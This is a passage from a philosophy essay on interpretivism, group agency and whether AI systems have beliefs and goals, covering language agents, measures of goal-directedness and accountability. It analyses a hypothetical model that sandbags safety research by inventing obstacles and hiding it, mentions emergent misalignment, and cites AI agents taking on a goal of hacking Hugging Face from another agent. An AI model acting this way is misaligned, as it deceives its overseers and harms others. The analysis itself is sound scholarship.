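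Interpretivists have a better answer than any of these four, which is to appeal to dispositions. Suppose a man decides to resign and dies that instant. He never shows any sign of his decision, but most people would say that he intended to resign, because he would have done so if he had lived. Likewise, if the university had abolished its odd rule a moment before the toss, the committees would have survived and could have told anyone who asked what they had meant to do. Strohmaier rejects this answer. He argues that interpretivists care about patterns that can be observed, and nobody could ever observe this one, so anyone who ascribes the disposition is only inferring it from the inner mechanism.

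This seems too strict. A glass that a factory melts down before anyone drops it was still fragile. Likewise, there can be a fact about what would have happened if the committees had survived, even if the only way to discover it is to ask the people who were in the room. But an interpretivist who says so has to give up the claim that observers can discover everything about a group's mind from the outside.

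Functionalists also have to explain what ties an intention to the right committee. Strohmaier suggests that an intention may have to be causally connected to the agent's representation of itself. Each committee would have its own such representation, realised in how the five members think of their deliberations. He offers this as one option among many and doesn't defend it in detail. He claims only that functionalists can look beyond outward behaviour for an answer, which interpretivists have ruled out doing.

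### Interpreting from the inside

In *Explaining collective agency* (2025), Fabian Corver argues that interpretivists should not treat a collective as a black box, disregarding its inner workings as they would a person's brain processes. He thinks the primary evidence for what a group believes, wants and intends should be the beliefs, desires and intentions of the members involved in its internal processes. He calls his position internalist, in contrast to the externalist interpretivism that Tollefsen's Ford example illustrates.

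On an internalist view, an interpreter can settle what the two committees believe by asking the five members what they thought they were deciding.

Internalists count a group's deliberations as evidence of what it believes, so it is fair to ask whether their view is still interpretivism. By Strohmaier's standard, it isn't an interesting kind. But nothing in interpretivism limits the interpreter to a group's outward behaviour. Someone who examines a person's brain is no longer interpreting, whereas someone who looks inside a company finds more people to interpret, and still assumes that they are roughly rational and asks what would make sense of what they do.

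Corver's claim is also about evidence, and what counts as evidence for a belief is a separate question from what the belief consists in. He can hold that Ford wants to sell more vans because the best interpretation of everything in and around Ford says so, and that the best interpretation relies mostly on what its people think. A functionalist would still want to find a state inside Ford with the right causes and effects. The two will nearly always agree about particular companies, but they would give different reasons. (For someone who accepts List's evidential reading, on which good interpretability is only a sign of agency, evidence from inside was never off limits.)

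So Corver keeps interpretivism but gives up one of the things that made it attractive as a theory of companies. If the members' states are the primary evidence, Tollefsen's ability to predict Ford without them counts for less. The sceptic who says that a company's beliefs add nothing to its members' beliefs also becomes harder to answer, since the interpreter now has to start with the members. The internalist will need to stress how the members' views combine, as in the directors' votes on doors and crews.

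Members' states may not always be the best evidence either. Corver's rule gives little guidance about the electricity company's billing system, because no employee has any view about what the customer owes. After Byrne's dishonest vote about the bow doors, the rule provides plenty of evidence, but that evidence conflicts, since only one of the three directors believes what the company officially holds. The internalist is better off than an outsider who knew nothing about Byrne's bonus and so would not have noticed the problem. But the internalist still has to decide whether the company believes the claim or has told a kind of lie.

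*New article from Fabian Corver on explaining collective agency*, a notice from SCOOP, Corver's research programme, suggests that the argument could affect how people analyse collectives, from political movements to corporations. The argument probably matters less for forecasting. Investors who want to know whether Ford will cut its prices can still make predictions from its outward behaviour, and they will soon learn if they are wrong.

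### What a company meant to do

Someone who wants to hold a company responsible needs to know more than how it would act. Suppose two shipping lines don't fit warning lights to their ships. At the first, the directors discussed the danger and decided not to pay for the lights. At the second, nobody ever raised the subject. Anyone who knew that both companies were short of money could have predicted that neither would buy lights. But the first company knowingly put its passengers at risk, while the second was careless, and most people would blame them differently.

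An interpretivist can point out that the two companies would behave differently in other circumstances. If an inspector asked about the doors, the first might give a prepared answer and the second a puzzled one. That difference in their dispositions is real, but it never shows if no inspector asks. After an accident, investigators have to work with what actually happened, and the quickest way to tell the companies apart is to read the minutes and question the directors.

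The Philosophers' Magazine's *When do groups know* makes a similar point about the invasion of Iraq. If the Bush administration is responsible for invading illegitimately, it matters that it knew, or at least should have known, that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Likewise, nobody can tell whether a group lied without knowing what it believed. It is easier to establish that a group should have known something, because one can sometimes judge this from the information available to it. That isn't enough to establish that the group lied, since someone who sincerely says something false is mistaken rather than lying.

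Like Strohmaier's committees, the boards of two companies can have the same members. Suppose that Ahmed, Byrne and Costa run both the shipping line and a second company that owns the ships, and that they decide at a single meeting to put off repairing a door. The decision looks the same to an outsider whichever company made it, and only the directors or their minutes can show which one did. Which company decided may matter a great deal to passengers seeking compensation if one of the companies has no money.

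Blomberg sees no obvious reason why a corporation that reliably responds to other agents in morally appropriate ways should also need the cognitive architecture that Huebner requires before anyone can hold it responsible. He suggests that the evidence of a group's sensitivity to norms lies more in how it deals with others than in how it processes information. This is plausible when the question is whether a company can be held responsible at all, since a company that answers a regulator's complaints, gives its reasons and changes its practice has shown that one can reason with it. Outward behaviour is a less plausible guide to what the company intended on a particular day, because a company that misled the regulator deliberately and one that did so by mistake may have sent the same letter.

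## Attributing beliefs and goals to AI systems

An investigator who wants to know what a company meant to do can read its minutes and question its directors, but an AI system has no directors to question. Even so, List thinks companies and AI systems are much the same kind of thing. He suggests that a group agent is a special case of AI whose hardware is social instead of electronic.

### Social hardware

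Functionalists hold that different materials can realise the same mind, and List applies this idea to agency. He counts at least three kinds of hardware: biological in people and animals, electronic in robots, and social, which consists of people following procedures. Rohit Parikh had already coined the phrase "social software" for things like voting systems, which one can analyse much like programs. On this view, the rule by which Ahmed, Byrne and Costa count their votes is part of their company's program. A company and a robot both have to combine information from several sources into coherent views and revise those views when something changes.

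List also compares Dennett's test with Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. List expects anything that people can successfully interpret as an agent to do well in a suitable imitation game, and vice versa. For a self-driving car, the game might be to handle busy traffic as a human driver would. Chatbots raise some doubt about this expectation, because they do very well in typed conversation but philosophers still disagree about whether they have beliefs.

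Companies differ from AI systems in having human beings as parts. Because a company's attitudes depend wholly on what its members contribute, List and Pettit needed a theorem about voting to answer the view that those attitudes are nothing more than the members' contributions. List admits that he has no such theorem for AI systems, but he doesn't think he needs one. A chess program's programmers may have no idea what move it will play next, so it would be implausible to call that move a summary of their opinions. The objection that we are really predicting the people behind the system, which was a serious problem in the case of Ford, therefore looks weaker for AI.

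A sceptic can raise another form of this objection about chatbots. Chatbots learn to write from text that people have written, so the sceptic can say that whoever interprets a chatbot is really interpreting the people who wrote that text.

### Libraries and librarians

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Its makers then usually adjust it so that people rate its answers highly. It produces text by repeatedly predicting and adding the next word or part of a word.

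Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a view they trace to the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. It passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own. They call their version "bibliotechnism" and, before raising a problem for it, defend it by arguing that even a new sentence can get its meaning from old ones. If a program replaces "Shakespeare" with "Plato" in "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the result is false but still meaningful, because both the name and the form of the sentence come from human writers.

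Newly invented names are a problem for the view that a language model's words refer to things only by inheriting their reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference if nobody in the training text had used that name for him. On a standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to somebody, so the model would need such an intention.

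Perhaps the intention that makes "Marion Starlight" refer to Robespierre belonged to the user who asked for the name. In reply, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a machine that feeds random prompts to a model, one of which happens to make the same request. They think the name would still refer to Robespierre, though no user intended anything. If the reader's intention were enough, a sentence formed in sand by the wind would also mean something. A sceptic can instead deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone and say that readers work out for themselves whom the description fits. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this view, though it means denying meaning to text that appears to have it.

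Interpretivists hold that a model has intentions if attributing them to it explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald judge such explanations by their accuracy, their power to make predictions in many circumstances, and how easy it is to derive predictions from them. Saying that an apple wants to reach the ground yields predictions in too few circumstances, as does saying that a lectern wants to stay put. Lederman and Mahowald also discuss ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' remarks back into questions. Someone might talk to ELIZA for an hour and conclude that it had a mind. Interpretivism implies that this person would be wrong, because ELIZA's blunders are predictable if we treat it as a lookup table but not if we treat it as a believer.

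Suppose someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what else is true of Lu. It may answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A complete explanation of these answers would go through billions of numbers, and nobody could use it to predict them. We can predict them by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. Attributing beliefs can help even when the model makes something up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If it constantly contradicted itself about Lu, attributing beliefs about Lu to it would be pointless, and if it did so about everything, interpretivists would say that it had no beliefs.

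This example is weaker than it looks because a rival explanation is just as easy to use. Perhaps the model writes whatever people usually write about history professors. To separate the two explanations, one would have to tell the model something unusual, such as that Lu never learned French and works from translations. If the model then has Lu reading letters in the Paris archives, that supports the rival explanation, whereas having Lu hire a translator supports attributing the belief to the model. Lederman and Mahowald cite experiments in which models had some success at keeping track of the things a text mentions, which is closer to the evidence interpretivists need.

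### Planning a party

The interpretivist's case is easier to make for programs that do more than answer prompts. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider what they call language agents, larger programs that contain a language model and store observations, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. In 2023 Park and colleagues put several of these agents into a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent recorded what it observed, used the language model to pick out important memories and draw general conclusions from them, and made a plan for the day that it could change in response to events.

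One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their suggestions into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that little would connect these conversations without the goal.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two versions of interpretivism. On the pure version, anything that can be interpreted as having a belief has that belief, while the supplemented version also requires some further condition. The pure version might imply that thermometers have beliefs, which is a reason to add a condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take Dennett to require that ascribing beliefs to a thing explain it better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact would. They conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on every viable version.

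The party planner meets Dennett's condition less easily. Its goal was written in plain English in a file, so a programmer who had read the file could have predicted a party without attributing desires to the agent. But the file didn't specify how the agent would invite people or what it would do with their suggestions. To predict that, the programmer would have to ask what somebody who wanted a good party would do, much as Tollefsen's reader of the Navy's rules still has to judge how the Navy sees an approaching boat. The supplemented version also lets sceptics propose further conditions that machines fail, such as having a body or a life to protect. The dispute is then about whether there is any reason for the condition besides excluding machines.

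### One agent or thousands

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, because they treat inner representations and settled dispositions to act as separate requirements. They think the evidence for inner representations is strong. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then trained a second, small program to read the board position from the model's internal activity. The program misjudged only 1.7% of the squares. This result impresses functionalists, but an interpretivist could accept it and still find the model's behavior too disorganised for the model to have beliefs.

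Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat. A slight change in a question's wording can make a language model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. They suggest two replies that deserve more work.

One reply to the objection that an AI system's goals conflict across conversations is that each conversation produces a new agent. On this view, the agent that plays chess with you today and the agent that wrote you a poem yesterday have different goals, and each does its own job well. This removes the conflict, perhaps too easily, since we could make any inconsistent person consistent by counting them as a new agent each day. The reply is much stronger when the behavior within each conversation is consistent.

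The other reply is that one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, and that the model often says things it doesn't believe. Dennett's point about rescuing an interpretation by attributing ever odder beliefs applies here. If every contradiction counts as a lie, no answer can count as evidence against the model's having beliefs. The reply is useful only if it predicts what the model will tell each user, for instance that it will agree both with a user who praises a policy and with one who attacks it.

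Coding agents, which write and repair software, give interpretivists better evidence. These agents break a large task into parts, write code in several files, run tests and change the plan when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this in terms of beliefs about the code, a desire to give users what they asked for, and intentions in the form of plans. But they leave open whether the agents have these attitudes, because the user supplies the goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agents' dispositions may be a patchwork left by different stages of training, with no clear order among their aims.

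It isn't clear why it should matter who supplied the goal. A builder gets the job from a client and still wants the wall to stand up. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had supplied the goal. Anyone defending the site would have done well to ask what the agents were after, regardless of where the goal came from. The patchwork is a bigger worry for interpretivists because it threatens the predictions themselves.

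### Quasi-beliefs

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a way to keep working while the dispute continues. He says a system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if its behavior can be interpreted as that of something that believes it is raining, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. Interpretivists give this account of belief itself, but Chalmers is only defining a new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. In the Simons Foundation abstract *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the language models we talk to as quasi-agents.

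The term "quasi-belief" is useful for practical questions. Whether a model takes itself to be writing code for Windows or Linux affects which commands it will use, and one can find out without first settling what a belief is. But the term leaves open whether a model's quasi-beliefs are actual beliefs, which matters to anyone who seriously wants to treat a machine as an agent. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) argues that we'll eventually have to answer that question. It also objects that, on this usage, ELIZA could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to, although the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree.

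Chalmers can give the same answer about ELIZA as Lederman and Mahowald, that treating it as a simple program works better, so it has few or no quasi-desires. He also thinks present language models have a consistent enough core to support many quasi-beliefs, though they may be too erratic on some subjects to have any. This seems right, but people who have seen the consistent core may expect it to extend further than it does.

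### Make-believe and over-ascription

Some philosophers think talk about what chatbots believe is a kind of pretending. Fintan Mallory, a fictionalist, holds that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless, and that we treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe, with the chatbot as a prop. People can still learn from the chatbot, as they can learn about nineteenth-century London from a novel. The view resembles Moen's claim that group agents are useful fictions, and it has the advantage of explaining why talking to a chatbot is worthwhile without attributing a mind to it.

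Lederman and Mahowald reply that the fact that the text appears meaningful is some evidence that it is. They add that accepting this doesn't require crediting a machine with beliefs, since a photocopier also produces meaningful pages. Interpretivists can also reply that in ordinary make-believe the players decide what the prop does, so a child's doll gets hungry when the child says so. A coding agent, however, will delete files or ask for a password whether or not anyone is pretending, and someone who asked what it was trying to do may have predicted this. A fictionalist can accept that the pretense is useful for prediction, but then has to explain why predictions based on this particular fiction keep coming true.

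The more common complaint is that interpretivism ascribes mental states too readily. DeVita makes this argument about artificial systems in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) draw on psychology to address the same problem in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. When Heider and Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and circles, viewers described a chase, a fight and an escape. People also read understanding into ELIZA, which had none. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for a similar effect, in which fluent language gives the impression of a mind much as a cloud can give the impression of a face.

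Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have argued that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues answer that models' accuracy can decline in long conversations. They add that more consistent models might only strengthen the illusion.

The psychological research shows that an impression of a mind is poor evidence of one. Interpretivists can accept this, since they judge attributions by whether the resulting predictions come true. Heider and Simmel's viewers could enjoy the chase without being able to predict anything, and the animators had settled in advance where each triangle would go. Freire and colleagues reply in effect that even accurate predictions wouldn't be enough, because the intentional stance, as they understand it, is a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what the thing is really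 like. That fits Dennett's position in 1971, but someone who wants to reject his later, stronger view needs an argument against it beyond the claim that the stance assumes so little.

### What exactly has the beliefs

If a chatbot has beliefs, it isn't obvious what has them. It could be the model, a large collection of numbers that answers millions of people at once, or a copy of the model running on a particular machine. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also lists what some philosophers call a virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whichever machines do the computing.

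Chalmers favors a candidate of this last kind. He argues that the quasi-agents we talk to are best understood as virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation, and he draws parallels with *Severance*, a television series about office workers who remember nothing of their home lives while at work. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with an online shopping cart. Computers in many places may track the cart's contents, and no single computer is the cart. Shoppers can still put things in it and find them there later, so it would be odd to call it unreal.

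An AI system's beliefs often belong to individual conversations rather than to the model as a whole. If one user says that she is a nurse and another says that he is fourteen, the same model may simultaneously treat the first as an adult and the second as a child. Interpreters will find contradictory beliefs if they treat the model as one agent, but two sensible sets of beliefs if they interpret each conversation separately. The case resembles Strohmaier's two committees with the same five members, except that here a separate transcript shows which beliefs belong to which conversation.

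Other patterns persist across conversations. *Where is the Mind?* discusses personas, the characters that a model learns to play in training. A model trained to write insecure code can start to behave like a villain on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers have also found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to such characters. *Where is the Mind?* therefore proposes two more candidates for the mind, one combining a persona with a conversation and the other combining a persona with a model. To predict that a model trained on insecure code will give cruel advice about a marriage, knowing its persona helps more than knowing what has been said in the conversation.

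The beliefs and goals might instead belong to the company that runs the system. Suppose a shop's chatbot keeps recommending the shop's own brand of kettle. If a new owner would have it recommend different kettles the next day, the preference is better ascribed to the shop. But if the chatbot would answer a customer's unusual question about limescale the same way whoever owned the shop, the shop isn't directing that answer.

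An interpretivist can choose different candidates for different purposes, since each may be best for predicting different things. People already do this when they predict some events by asking what a minister wants and others by asking what the government wants. The claim that "the AI believed it" is therefore incomplete until the speaker says which candidate held the belief.

### Testing for an agent

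So far the evidence has consisted of judgments about which explanation sounds better. In Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, the comparison became a calculation. They divided possible descriptions of a system into two kinds. An agent description gives a goal and predicts that the system will mostly do what serves it. A device description gives a rule for responding to what is in front of the system, without any goal. They started by giving the two kinds equal odds and updated these by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. This gives

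P(agent | behavior) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, gave to the behavior that the observer saw, and D is the probability that the device descriptions gave to it.

They tested this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons, each a possible goal. Each device rule chose the triangle's next move based on what it was facing and its last action, which allows more than a hundred trillion different rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favored an agent by nearly a thousand to one. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favored a device by hundreds of millions to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because no simple rule would have got it there.

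One triangle moved along the walls. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" predicted its path far better than any of the four goals did. But avoiding walls, which one might say the triangle wanted to do, wasn't one of those goals, so the result depended on which goals the experimenters had listed. Similarly, they call their definition of agency relative because it depends on what the observer already knows and assumes.

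The calculation also explains Dennett's harder cases. For a thermostat, "keep the room near the set temperature" and "if it is too cold, start heating" are about equally simple, so the thermostat is a borderline case. A network that plays the board game Go may just react to the current position, but writing down its reactions takes an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" takes a few words.

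An observer with unlimited computing power would see less difference between agents and devices, because it could write one program that turns any goal into behavior and add it to any device description. Treating an agent as a device would lengthen the description by at most the fixed length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well as description length. Treating something as an agent is then worthwhile partly because it saves calculation, as it did for Dennett's chess player in the Game of Life.

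### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. They call the answer maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. For each level of success that a system might have in pursuing the goal, they construct the most random behavior that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing about the system except the goal and its degree of success. In the simplest case, the chance of picking an option grows with how well the option serves the goal, at a rate set by a number β. If β is zero the choices are random, and if it is very large the system nearly always picks the best option. Then, for decisions taken one after another,

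MEG = maxᵦ E[ Σ ( log Pᵦ(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is the decision the system takes in situation s, n is the number of options it has, and Pᵦ is the probability the goal model gives that decision. E is the average over what the system actually does. MEG measures how much better the goal model predicts the system's decisions than guessing does, summed over all the decisions and using the β that predicts best.

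"Measuring Goal-Directedness" illustrates its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), with a mouse that can run towards some cheese or away from it. If the mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG is 0.19 nats, or about 0.28 bits. If it always does so, its MEG is 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the maximum for a choice between two options. A lectern has only one option, so its MEG is zero whatever desires anyone ascribes to it.

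Suppose a robot comes to 100 forks in a corridor and takes the branch leading to its charging point at 90 of them. Someone with no idea which branch it will take needs one bit to record each choice, or 100 bits in all. Someone who assumes that it heads for the charger nine times in ten needs only about 0.15 bits for each choice that leads there and 3.3 bits for each that doesn't, or about 47 bits in all. Attributing the goal to the robot therefore saves about 53 bits, and picking that goal from a list of a thousand takes only about ten.

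Suppose the charger always lay to the right. The rule "turn right nine times in ten" also needs 47 bits, and it is shorter to state because it doesn't mention a charger. The record of 100 choices therefore gives no reason to prefer the goal model. Moving the charger to the left and watching the robot at, say, 20 more forks would distinguish the two. If it turns right at 18 of them, the goal model needs about 60 bits for these choices and the rule needs about nine. If it turns left at 18, the figures are reversed.

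MEG alone would not reveal that the robot merely turns right, because it compares the goal's predictions with guessing, not with simpler rules. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a change of circumstances can alter the score, and they suggest that intervening on a system might separate its true goals from ones that happened to fit. MEG would also give a mouse that always ran away from the cheese the same score as one that always ran towards it, unless one adjusted the formula to make the first score negative. If the observer doesn't know the goal and searches for the one that predicts best, the search may settle on a goal that is too narrow. In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, a program could finish anywhere in a row of squares and always went to the nearest, so reaching that square appeared to be its only goal.

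The result depends most on which outcomes the observer looks at. Any system whose actions are fully predictable is perfectly goal-directed towards doing exactly what it does. So, as MacDermott and colleagues say, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful.

### Later results

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues from such difficulties that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching behavior or by looking for goals inside the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) reaches a milder view mathematically. It treats the stance as optional and holds that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent. An interpretivist has reason to accept the milder view, since Brown and Jones could each interpret Ella well. The stronger view doesn't follow from it,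 because although observers choose which goals to test, the number of bits a given goal saves doesn't depend on who calculates it.

However, Bellot and colleagues proved in 2025 that differences between the world and a system's representation of it limit what anyone can infer about the system's goals from its behavior. For example, a man who keeps walking into a glass door may not know it is there, so his behavior doesn't show that he wants to hit his head. In the same year, Everitt and colleagues found that they could measure how fully a language model uses its abilities to pursue a goal separately from how well it performs.

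Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined both the behavior and the internal activity of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B. They asked it to find its way to a goal square on grids that varied in size and number of walls. It made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, as one would expect if it was trying to reach the goal and found those grids harder. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which counts against the model following a simple rule such as "mostly go right".

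The next experiment added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time and reached the goal somewhat less often than on the same grids without a key.

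An interpreter could say that the model believed it might need the key later, or that it had a mild desire for keys as well as a desire to reach the goal. Or perhaps it was following a habit from its training text, in which a character who comes across a key usually takes it. The behavior described so far doesn't decide between these explanations. Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. For List, good interpretability is supposed to be evidence of internal structure like this. Someone who takes the constitutive reading of interpretivism can also use the map to find out when a wrong move came from a false belief about where the goal was.

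There is still no agreed definition of "goal" or "belief" for AI systems. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* listed precise definitions of both terms as something mathematicians had yet to supply. It noted that in the meantime people can measure the hardest tasks at which an AI system succeeds about half the time, which doesn't require deciding what a goal is.

### When a model holds back

Suppose staff at an AI company notice their language model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. They give it matched coding tasks, sometimes presented as research into making AI safe and sometimes as research into making it more capable. The model completes 10% of the tasks presented as safety research and 16% of those presented as capability research.

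The most natural way to describe this would be to say that the model believes some of the work is wrong, doesn't want to help with it, and does it badly without saying so. Attributing these attitudes to the model would have some support if some of the tasks involved, say, teaching models to evade the systems that monitor them, and if the model did worst on the tasks that its written reasoning expressed moral doubts about.

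The model can also be described as a device that does less when a request mentions safety research. This description fits the 10% and the 16% equally well and doesn't involve doubts. But a device that responded only to the label would do less whether or not a particular task was troubling. So the staff could check whether the model also did worse on work labelled as capabilities research that raised the same doubts, and whether it did better on safety research that raised none.

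A third explanation is that the safety version of the tasks was harder, though this would be unlikely if an earlier model had done equally well on both versions. The staff might also discover that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Someone who ascribes doubts to the model could accept this, since training may explain how the model came to have them. To explain the concealment, they would have to ascribe something more to the model, because a model with moral doubts and nothing to hide could simply have refused.

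## The difference between predicting an agent and holding it to account

Staff who find out why their AI model does worse on safety research can predict its behavior better, but they still don't know whether it wronged anyone by holding back. That depends on whether it owed them its best work, and no one can work out what an agent owes just by predicting what it will do.

### A late delivery

A bakery orders flour from a mill, a company with a few dozen employees, and the mill promises to deliver on Friday. The baker predicts that the flour will come, as she might predict rain. She also holds the mill to its promise, much as she might expect a guest to wipe his feet.

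Suppose a customer expects a mill to deliver her flour on Friday, and it doesn't come. Her forecast was wrong, so she revises her view of the mill. Perhaps it believed she wanted the flour on Monday, or perhaps it cares more about pleasing a supermarket that buys fifty times as much. If she settles on the second explanation, she will expect her small orders to arrive late in busy weeks. If next month's order is late in a busy week, her new forecast was right, and as a predictor she has nothing left to correct.

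The promise works the other way round. When the flour doesn't come, she still thinks the mill owed it to her, and she faults the mill. An accurate forecast doesn't excuse the mill either. If it has been late with four of her last ten orders, she can sensibly expect the next one on time with a probability of about 60%, but the mill still owes her every order on time.

She draws on the same facts for both purposes, but does different things with them.

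| Why the flour is late | What the baker now predicts | What happens to her demand |
|---|---|---|
| The mill misread the date | Punctual delivery if she confirms the date | It stands, though she may excuse a slip |
| The mill gave her flour to the supermarket | Late delivery in busy weeks | It stands, and she resents the choice |
| A flood closed the only road | Punctual delivery in dry weather | It stands, but the mill didn't flout it |
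| The owners have left and only an automatic order page still runs | No flour | She has nobody to press it on |

The mill's preference for the supermarket, its biggest customer, improves her forecast, and she also holds it against the mill. So the facts used to predict an agent are often also evidence for blaming it. But that preference would give her no grounds for complaint if the mill had promised her nothing.

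A firm that has broken a promise can also answer for it. Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone a few weeks after launch, and the executive Gregory Lee signed a letter in three American newspapers admitting that "we fell short on this promise". Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, observes that Lee may never have been involved in designing the phone, so the letter makes little sense as a personal apology. Some philosophers suspect that corporate apologies are a trick to shift blame from people to an abstraction. Whoever was really apologising, Lee addressed the letter to customers who had a claim on the company. An investor forecasting phone sales would use the apology only as evidence for the forecast.

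### Resentment and management

In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson (1963) traced blame to how much people mind the attitudes that others' actions reveal. If someone accidentally treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Strawson called responses such as resentment and gratitude "reactive attitudes", and held that they rest on a demand for some degree of goodwill or regard. We feel indignation when someone fails to meet this demand in treating others, and guilt when we fail to meet it ourselves.

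Strawson contrasted this involvement with what he called the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. It can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. He wrote that you may fight a person you see this way, but "you cannot quarrel with him".

Strawson also sorted the pleas that people make when someone has done harm. "He didn't know" and "They left him no alternative" suggest that the harm was compatible with proper regard for the victim, and they leave the man a responsible agent. "He's only a child" is a reason to stop making the ordinary demand for regard of him at all. The flood excuses the mill in the first way. The abandoned order page is closer to the second case, and once the baker understands what it is, she will stop writing angry messages to it and warn other customers.

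People can also take the objective attitude towards normal adults, as a matter of policy, out of curiosity, or to escape the strain of a relationship, though Strawson thought nobody could keep this up for long. So managing someone doesn't imply that they are unfit for blame.

One difficulty for the contrast between revising and demanding is that people also keep standards for many things they don't hold to account, and find fault when those things fall short. If a thermostat lets the pipes freeze, the householder still thinks it should have kept the house warm, so she calls it broken and gets it repaired. Holding something to account also involves addressing a complaint to it and expecting it to recognise the claim and then deliver, explain itself or make amends. A baker expects this of a mill that hasn't delivered her flour, but nobody expects it of a thermostat.

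Altner raises a different problem for extending Strawson's account to companies. If blame is a response to good or ill will, companies must be capable of such will, but most theories of group agency explain action only as the result of beliefs and desires. The baker might reply that she wants the mill to give her claim some weight when it decides who gets the flour, not to feel warmth toward her. A company might do so through its procedures, though it is harder to say whether that amounts to having a will.

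### Owing something to someone

A baker in another town who has never bought anything from the mill might hear the story and call the mill grasping. She might even be indignant on the first baker's behalf, but she can't ask for a refund. The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility that separate these cases. Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that an action is attributable to someone, in Watson's sense, if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for it if it is fair to sanction her for it.

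The mill's choice to put the supermarket first is attributable to the mill because it reflects what the mill cares about. The mill is also accountable to the baker, because it had promised her the flour and could have kept its word. If she had agreed to let the supermarket go first, the choice would reflect the same priorities, but penalising the mill for it would be unfair. Fairness matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes, philosophers often take blameworthiness to involve liability to sanction. Whether a penalty is fair also depends on the kind of control and information that List requires for responsibility.

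*Holding others responsible* (2009) quotes Watson's remark that responsibility is a "triadic relationship", in which an individual or group is responsible to others for something. Prediction doesn't require anyone to whom the agent is responsible, so a stranger can predict that the mill will be late as well as a customer can.

Even attributability requires more than successful prediction. On Watson's view, as quoted on the philosophy blog The Fourth Heaven (2008), it opens an individual to appraisal "as an adopter of ends". A shepherd may predict that wolves will attack because they are hungry and his dogs are away, and move his lambs indoors. He may also call the wolves cunning without criticising their priorities, because he doesn't suppose that they weighed his livelihood against their hunger and chose badly.

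Philosophers disagree about how fundamental Watson's distinction is. *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011) also describes it as the difference between being responsible and holding responsible. Either way, someone who has shown that the intentional stance predicts a company's behavior still has to show that this behavior expresses the company's own values, and then that the company owes somebody an answer for it.

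### Dennett's own line

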